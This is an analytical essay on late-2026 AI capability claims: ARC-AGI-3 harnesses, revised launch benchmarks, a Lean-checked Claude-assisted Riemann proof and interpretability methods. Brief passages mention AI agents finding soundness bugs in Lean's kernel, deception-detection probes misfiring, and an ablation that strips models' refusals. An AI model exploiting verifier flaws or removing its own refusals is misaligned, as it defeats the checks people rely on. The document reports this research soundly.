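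In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. When the model cannot reason privately, it may work through the problem in its reply, which the harness preserves. This is a guess, but comparing the length and content of the replies in the two runs could test it.

### Is it fair to take away a player's memory?

OpenAI argues that the higher score reflects how people actually use its models. It trains them to keep their private reasoning during a task, and they do so in both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. When a harness discards the reasoning after every move, the model has to work out the game again each time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that retained reasoning and compaction together had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

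The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the human baseline corresponds more closely to the Provider Adapter than to the Standard harness. A person playing under the Standard harness's conditions would have to forget their reasoning after each move and continue from written notes, and might do quite badly.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it is minimal and treats every company's model alike, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the challenge. ARC Prize also had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, since in early tests a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. When a harness is tuned to known games, the score can reflect the ingenuity of the people who built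 it.

The Duke result does not count against Astra's 99.9%, which covers a whole set of private games. OpenAI also says that its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all users of a company's API, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

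Testing every model through a common interface may still put some at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning also loses more performance when the harness removes that reasoning than a model trained to write everything down.

The Provider Adapter is the better test of what a system can do, because it includes the memory that customers get. Comparing two models, however, requires the same harness for both. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW repeated that comparison in its launch coverage, but later gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%. Astra therefore still has a large lead of 54.9 percentage points that the harness cannot explain.

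TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If Nvidia tailored the harness to the games, the result resembles Duke's. If not, Astra was not the only model that could finish ARC-AGI-3 with suitable memory and tools, although clearing every level is easier than clearing them in as few moves as a person.

Researchers also disagree about why models do badly without such help. ARC Prize inferred from the Duke result that trouble reading the grid was not the cause, since the same model could play from the same kind of input once it had a suitable strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception affects performance more than planning does. If so, a low score measures a model's ability to learn rules less well than the test's designers intended.

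### Fewer moves than people

In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even when they could finish the games.

An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning steps do not count, so a model can consider a thousand possibilities before it presses a key. People could also think before they moved, but they had about 20 minutes per game, and their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The number of actions measures how much experience of a game a player needs to master it, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. It does not measure how much computation the player does with that experience.

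Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but it cost about 27 times as much per game. The 99.9% run averaged about $340 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### The part the testers could not read

ARC Prize publishes replays that show each move Astra made. A tester can verify the score, and therefore the claim about the whole system's performance, using these moves and the human baseline. This doesn't require access to the hidden reasoning state, but explaining what produced the moves is difficult without it.

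ARC Prize bases its claim about symbolic world models on notes that Astra chose to carry forward, which is how the Standard harness works. The evidence that Astra outplays people comes from the Provider Adapter, where Astra could also rely on a hidden state. ARC Prize says it does not see this state. So the clearest evidence about Astra's method comes from the condition in which it scored lower. Astra may use the same kind of model in both conditions, but it might depend less on tidy notes when it has a richer memory.

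Testers could still learn something about a state they cannot read by letting Astra master a game and then changing one rule without warning. If Astra planned a whole sequence of moves that would have worked under the old rule, that would be evidence that the state contains a model of the rules, and stronger evidence than if its play became erratic.

A model behind a company's interface may also have tools that the tester does not know about. ARC Prize's paper acknowledges this by calling the interface a "blackbox", and ARC Prize's policy is to leave extra tools off by default. But it can only control the settings that OpenAI offers, so its result is for a service that OpenAI operates. Nothing suggests that Astra had hidden tools, but attributing the result to the network alone depends partly on trusting OpenAI.

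Much of this opacity is OpenAI's choice, since the company let METR read Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. ARC Prize could in principle get similar access for Astra. The reasoning would probably show whether Astra was stating rules and testing them, but written reasoning is always imperfect evidence, and it would not show how the weights compute a move.

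ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third arrangement, a research harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This evidence is more readable because the programs model the game's rules in a form that people can inspect, even though the process that wrote them remains hidden. Anyone can run such a program against the game and see where its predictions fail. ARC Prize rightly treats the results as the combined work of Astra and its tools.

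The scores from these harnesses can't show whether Astra was trained on similar games. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on material like its first two tests, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning translated them into the colours used in ARC puzzles. ARC Prize reports nothing comparable for Astra, and it designed the private games to differ from the public ones. But a company could generate large numbers of similar games, and training on them would raise the score in either harness. OpenAI's footnote describes the two harness settings but not the training data, so only outside-the-box access would settle the question.

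### From a score to "the AGI era"

At a press conference on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Neither man was neutral, since Brockman helps run OpenAI and Nvidia is one of its major partners.

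AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, which makes their statements hard to confirm or refute. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson makes the same complaint about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools and memory. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the two harnesses show how much tools and memory can matter on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

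ARC Prize, whose result was the most striking evidence for the claim that Astra is AGI, declined to endorse it. It called Astra a step change in what leading models can do but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI yet. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to Astra can try to confirm this.

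Brockman and Huang had offered no test, so the AGI Society reviewed the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other OpenAI systems, such as an unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Missing results do not count against Astra, but a claim of generality needs evidence across many dimensions, and much of that evidence did not exist.

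Some of the available results were unimpressive. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. TNW reports that Astra invented false answers less often than Sol and did better on long pieces of knowledge work, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI printed the nearly identical index scores in its own launch table, and the index covers different tests from the ones on which Astra excelled, so Live Science goes too far in writing that these findings contradict OpenAI's.

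The flat index makes it harder to read the ARC-AGI-3 result as a rise in general ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that models' scores on different benchmarks are usually correlated, yet Astra gained 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 and almost nothing on an average of other tests. This could happen if Astra became much better at learning unfamiliar games and the index includes few tests of that skill. It could also happen if training concentrated on some kinds of task at the expense of others.

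### Figures that changed after the launch

Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. According to TNW, the announcement's figure for Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two Anthropic scores on a medical test went up, so not every change favoured Astra.

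Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities also rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that a 300-turn limit had reduced the lower score, and that customers would not face it. TNW objects that the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's table, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort, so the change looks like a switch from one valid run to another. As a result, the two most quoted facts about Astra, the 99.9% score and the comparison with people on 96% of levels, describe different runs, because the comparison comes from the run that scored 98.6%.

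Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the revisions were "benchmaxxing", or repeating evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain each revision. Outsiders can trace the ARC-AGI-3 figure because ARC Prize published every run, but they cannot trace the hallucination rate, which comes from OpenAI's internal test. Reuel and Hardy found that the documentation for that test omitted the number of questions.

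Rankings kept changing through the autumn. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, although the models had not changed. A day later, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead.

ARC Prize has not replaced the test that Astra saturated, and in late November 2026 its testing policy still listed only ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. It has said its next generation of tests might examine whether AI systems can improve themselves and innovate without a fixed goal. Such a test would be harder to score than ARC-AGI-3, which can count moves because every level has a definite winning state. Without one, someone would have to judge whether an invention is any good.

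## When can a result be trusted without understanding the system that produced it?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof, which he had made with the company's model Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code. Nobody can read that much code in full, and Alpöge himself did not understand all of the argument. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two communities of specialists declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They did not need to understand Claude to do so, because they had checked the proof itself.

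### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 are divisible only by 1 and themselves, and they become rarer as numbers get larger. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many there are below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, as Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error always stays small. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ above 2,657 the error is less than

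$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For one million, this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 129. For $x = 10^{24}$, it guarantees that Gauss's estimate is accurate to about one part in eight billion.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, numbers with two coordinates that can be plotted on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero lies on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2. Computers had already located more than ten trillion zeros on that line. Mathematicians did not accept this as a proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and a single one elsewhere would refute the hypothesis.

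### How Lean checks a proof that nobody can read

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* explains that Lean uses a large program to translate the author's shorthand into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel to check every step of the translation against fixed rules. For example, given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", the kernel will accept "12 is even" but not "every even number is a multiple of 4".

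The kernel can check a proof without using its overall strategy, because the conclusion follows if each step follows from earlier ones. Similarly, a chip adds correctly if the unit for each column does. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one kernel checked Alpöge's entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

But a proof that Lean accepts may not prove what its author claims. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any such proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that Alpöge's proof passed all four.

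Buzzard begins with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. Anyone who knows the hypothesis and a little Lean can compare it with the definition.

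Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. In about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

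Next, the code has to compile, which means Lean can process all of it without errors. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and said he could make no claims about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 175,187 files and obtained the same raw proof.

The code must also prove the right statement. In a library this large, some file could redefine a familiar term so that a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" meant something trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. An author can also leave a gap by typing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the result. Sutherland found that the theorem depends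 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, the proof must not exploit a flaw in Lean itself, which has become a realistic worry. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and cites two August reports of bugs that affected the kernel's soundness. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another written in a different language.

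One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent if ordinary set theory is. Claude wrote both the kernel and its consistency proof under close human supervision, so one product of Claude was checking another. That would be troubling if con-leche were the only checker, but kernels by other authors also accepted Alpöge's proof.

The declaration of full confidence came slightly early. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 22 November Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the complete exported proof. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels accepted this version.

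Human referees could not fully verify a shorter proof, the one Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99%" sure. Hales then organized a machine check, which took until 2014.

### What people understand of the proof

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them even though they are still working out why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but it also has a gap, an arithmetic bound that it leaves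 unproved. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) maps the argument and shows that these gaps are in its hardest part.

According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a team in Zagreb used dozens of AI agents, working for four days, to turn the whole proof into ordinary mathematical prose. The team's leader, Siniša Slijepčević, says a professional mathematician could check the text but would probably need several years. Until someone does, readers can't assume from its fluency that it explains the code correctly.

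The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but it requires more than a correct proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians as conditions. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute called the announcement historic but announced no award. It wrote that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its president has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

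### Who had the decisive ideas?

Lean can establish that the theorem is proved, but not that Claude contributed the decisive ideas. That claim rests mainly on Alpöge's word. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps. He began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. By his account, he replaced that technique with a sequence of transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed.

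His testimony deserves some weight, because he had wanted to solve this problem since his student days and is giving away much of the credit. But he also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had gone public the day before. He rejects a cynical reading of the timing. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge also concedes that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The same note gives the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. He later called this figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Machines have checked the proof, so the joke doesn't affect it, but nobody has checked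 his account of the discovery in the same way.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz divided the credit differently. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". He thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

Maier notes that the code contains no comments. Slijepčević says that people had to interpret it to discover that some key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. If the code doesn't identify the published work it relies on, it can hardly show whether a step came from Alpöge or Claude.

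Dated logs of Alpöge's conversations with Claude would be much better evidence, although they could omit an idea he had away from the keyboard. Another test would be to give Claude the same starting point and see how far it got without him, but outsiders cannot do this because, according to IBTimes Australia, he used an internal version of the model.

According to Anthropic's own account of its Fermat project, Claude worked largely autonomously for eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the project shows more about Claude's ability to formalize known mathematics than about its ability to invent new mathematics.

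OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result raises similar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted hours earlier about progress he and Alpöge had made. Their work built on a research program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

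Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", Hindustan Times reports. Both groups used Lean, which can check their theorems but can't show what either group knew about the other's work. OpenAI had not released its model, so other researchers could not test whether it would find the solution without the same help. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but that doesn't establish who deserves credit for the September result.

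Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described without settling the dispute over credit, but finding out how much Claude added would require records of what the scientists told it and when. If the group had already supplied the central finding, Claude's contribution may have been closer to an analysis than a discovery.

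### From one theorem to superintelligence

Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, concluded from the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, meaning cars that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a person could (NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

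Musk is right that the result is extraordinary. If Claude did what Alpöge says, the result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read, because no proof had been published for it to memorize. According to Understanding AI, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so Musk did not pick an obscure success after the fact.

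The proof is much weaker evidence of breadth. It is one success from a vast range of tasks, and it was the joint work of Claude, Alpöge and Lean. Mathematics also suits this kind of system unusually well, because Lean can reject a wrong step as soon as someone tries it. The finished proof does not show how many wrong steps Claude suggested. DeepMind's scale rates performance and breadth separately, so a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still be narrow. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

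LeCun's argument has a better logical form, since a single failure can refute a claim to do everything. But the system in question must fail at a task that the claim covers. The lack of level-5 cars shows what existing driving systems cannot do, but nobody had tested the internal version of Claude as a driver. DeepMind's definition of AGI also leaves out physical tasks, and OpenAI's probably does too. LeCun's examples would count against Musk's "superintelligence" only if Musk first said that the term includes such tasks.

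One reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. This is Chollet's point about prior knowledge, and it weakens the comparison with 20 hours. But it doesn't fully answer LeCun's complaint, because companies have billions of hours of driving data and still haven't built such a car.

### Where the checkers run out

A good checker can make an unreliable source useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a model's proposed proofs are correct, and that a checker accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

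$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 99.99\%$$

If a reviewer who accepts 5% of wrong proofs replaces the checker, the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls to about 17%, even though the model is the same. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and later retracted three of them because of a sign error. Buzzard notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

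A computer can confirm that an experiment's code runs and that its numbers are reproducible, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment answers the question and whether the conclusion follows. The original authors knew the questions well but might have favoured their own approach, so a panel that did not know which work came from a machine would be more convincing. The sample is also tiny. With two rejections out of two, the agents' true acceptance rate could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% level. The study is better evidence that agents can complete the engineering and still produce unsatisfactory research than of how often this happens.

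### Reliability in place of transparency

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept Humphreys' view that computer simulations are essentially opaque. They argue that people can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. They call this *computational reliabilism*. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the software and comparing its output with the world, checking that results hold up under different assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

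The Riemann proof fits this view well. Several kernels accept it, specialists have vetted the definition, and people have found and fixed earlier bugs. Some kernels are also transparent in a way Claude is not, because people can read their code and one has a proof of its own consistency. Mathematicians therefore don't have to treat the whole process as a black box.

The view is harder to apply to Claude itself, because reliability is a rate of success and depends on which tasks one counts. "Claude's answers", "Claude's proofs that pass Lean" and "Claude's work in number theory with an expert" describe overlapping processes with very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised for reliabilist theories of knowledge in 1998. Even Lean's record on human proofs became an uncertain guide to its reliability once AI agents began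 searching for flaws in its kernel.

For a particular use, people can measure a system's success rate on the tasks that matter. A hospital could do this for a system that reads one kind of scan, without knowing how the system works. Using Claude's reliability to support a claim of general intelligence requires evidence from a far wider range of tasks, including tasks that nobody has built a checker for.

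## What has looking inside networks shown about how they solve problems?

When a task has no automatic checker, people can still try to find out how a system reaches its answers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the numbers inside a network to work out what procedure it follows. They have explained a few very small networks almost completely, along with small parts of some large ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

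### What a network encodes and what it uses

While a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes three levels of evidence: behaviour, representation and mechanism. Suppose a network adds numbers. For behavioural evidence, a tester asks for 47 + 38 and gets 85. For evidence about representation, a researcher finds a pattern in the activations that appears whenever the ones column produces a carry. For evidence about mechanism, the researcher erases that pattern during the calculation, and the network answers 75. Only the third result shows that the network used the pattern to reach 85.

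Researchers usually look for representations with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some property from the activations. For example, they might run the network on thousands of sums, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", train the probe on the activations from most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe is right 99% of the time in the test, the activations contain enough information to tell the two kinds of sum apart.

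This doesn't prove that the network uses the information. The activations also contain the two numbers in some form, so a powerful probe could learn to add them itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by trying the same probe on a network with random weights. But even a simple probe may find information that the network never uses.

A probe can also respond to something that tends to accompany the property. In a position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in language models. The probes often labelled honest examples as deception when they resembled it, as with sarcasm or a model translating someone else's lie.

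To find out what a network uses, researchers need a causal intervention, which means changing the network's activations and observing the effect on its output. They can erase a pattern of activations, which is called ablation, or replace it with a different one. They also need a control, because damaging a network at random will change its answers too. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a single pattern behind several models' refusals of harmful requests. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

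A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the pattern that best predicts a behaviour is not always the one that best controls it. A researcher may have found the right information but altered it in the wrong way.

### A network explained almost completely

The best-understood example is a network that adds on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. On this clock 70 + 60 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

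At first the network memorized the training sums, and it soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it had never seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. A full turn brings it back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 113. It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is close to

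$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $k$ takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each $\alpha_k$ is a positive weight. The answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 70 + 60 and the correct answer 17, $a+b-c$ is 113, so all five angles are whole turns and all five cosines are 1. The table compares this with three wrong answers, with every weight set to 1 for simplicity:

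| Answer $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One wave would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $k=14$ alone, the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, so a slight error anywhere in the network could reverse their order. The other waves peak in different places, so all the waves peak together only at 17, the correct answer. Added together, the waves give no wrong answer a score above 2.59.

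The score depends only on $a+b-c$, so for any $a$ and $b$ on the clock, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59. Anyone who knows that a network follows this formula therefore knows that it will be right on sums nobody has tried.

The evidence that the network follows the formula comes partly from its weights, which repeat in regular waves, and partly from experiments that removed parts of its computation. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the network's error significantly. Removing everything else lowered the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Erasing the ten patterns (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the last step uses raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

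Because the formula leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, it does not quite guarantee that the actual network will answer correctly. But the researchers could check every answer by running all 12,769 sums, so they did not need the explanation to verify this network. The explanation is useful because it shows that training on less than a third of the cases can produce a general procedure that nobody wrote. This counts against the claim that networks can only store and recombine what they have seen.

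Looking inside also showed that the circuit for adding on the circle formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's error on unseen sums hardly changed. The error fell only later, when training removed the memorized answers. For several thousand passes, a tester with black-box access would have seen only a network that had memorized its training data.

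The network's general procedure works only for this task. The network cannot take the number 113 as an input, and its waves fit only a clock with 113 hours. Finding a general method inside a network therefore falls far short of finding general intelligence, which would require methods for many tasks and some way of choosing among them.

Nanda and colleagues explained nearly the whole network, but it had only 512 neurons in its main processing layer, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. An explanation of one network may not apply to another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different ways of adding on a clock.

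Researchers can also miss a simple method because they use the wrong mathematics. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed one with a transform suited to multiplication. The network turned out to convert multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$ (27 is three full turns of seven, plus 6). To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 on this clock. The ordinary product, 12, is also 5 on this clock. If a critic looks inside a network and finds no clear method, that is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a general one, because the critic may have the wrong tools.

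### Do networks learn the rules behind their data?

Clock arithmetic has one short rule, but most of what an intelligent system has to deal with has a state that changes over time. Critics and defenders of AI disagree about whether networks learn to represent this state or learn only surface patterns in the data. Researchers have used the board game Othello to study this question.

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. They never showed it the board or told it the rules, but only about 0.01% of the next moves it suggested were illegal.

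The researchers then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Their best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So most of the information came from what the network had learned, not from the probes' own computation.

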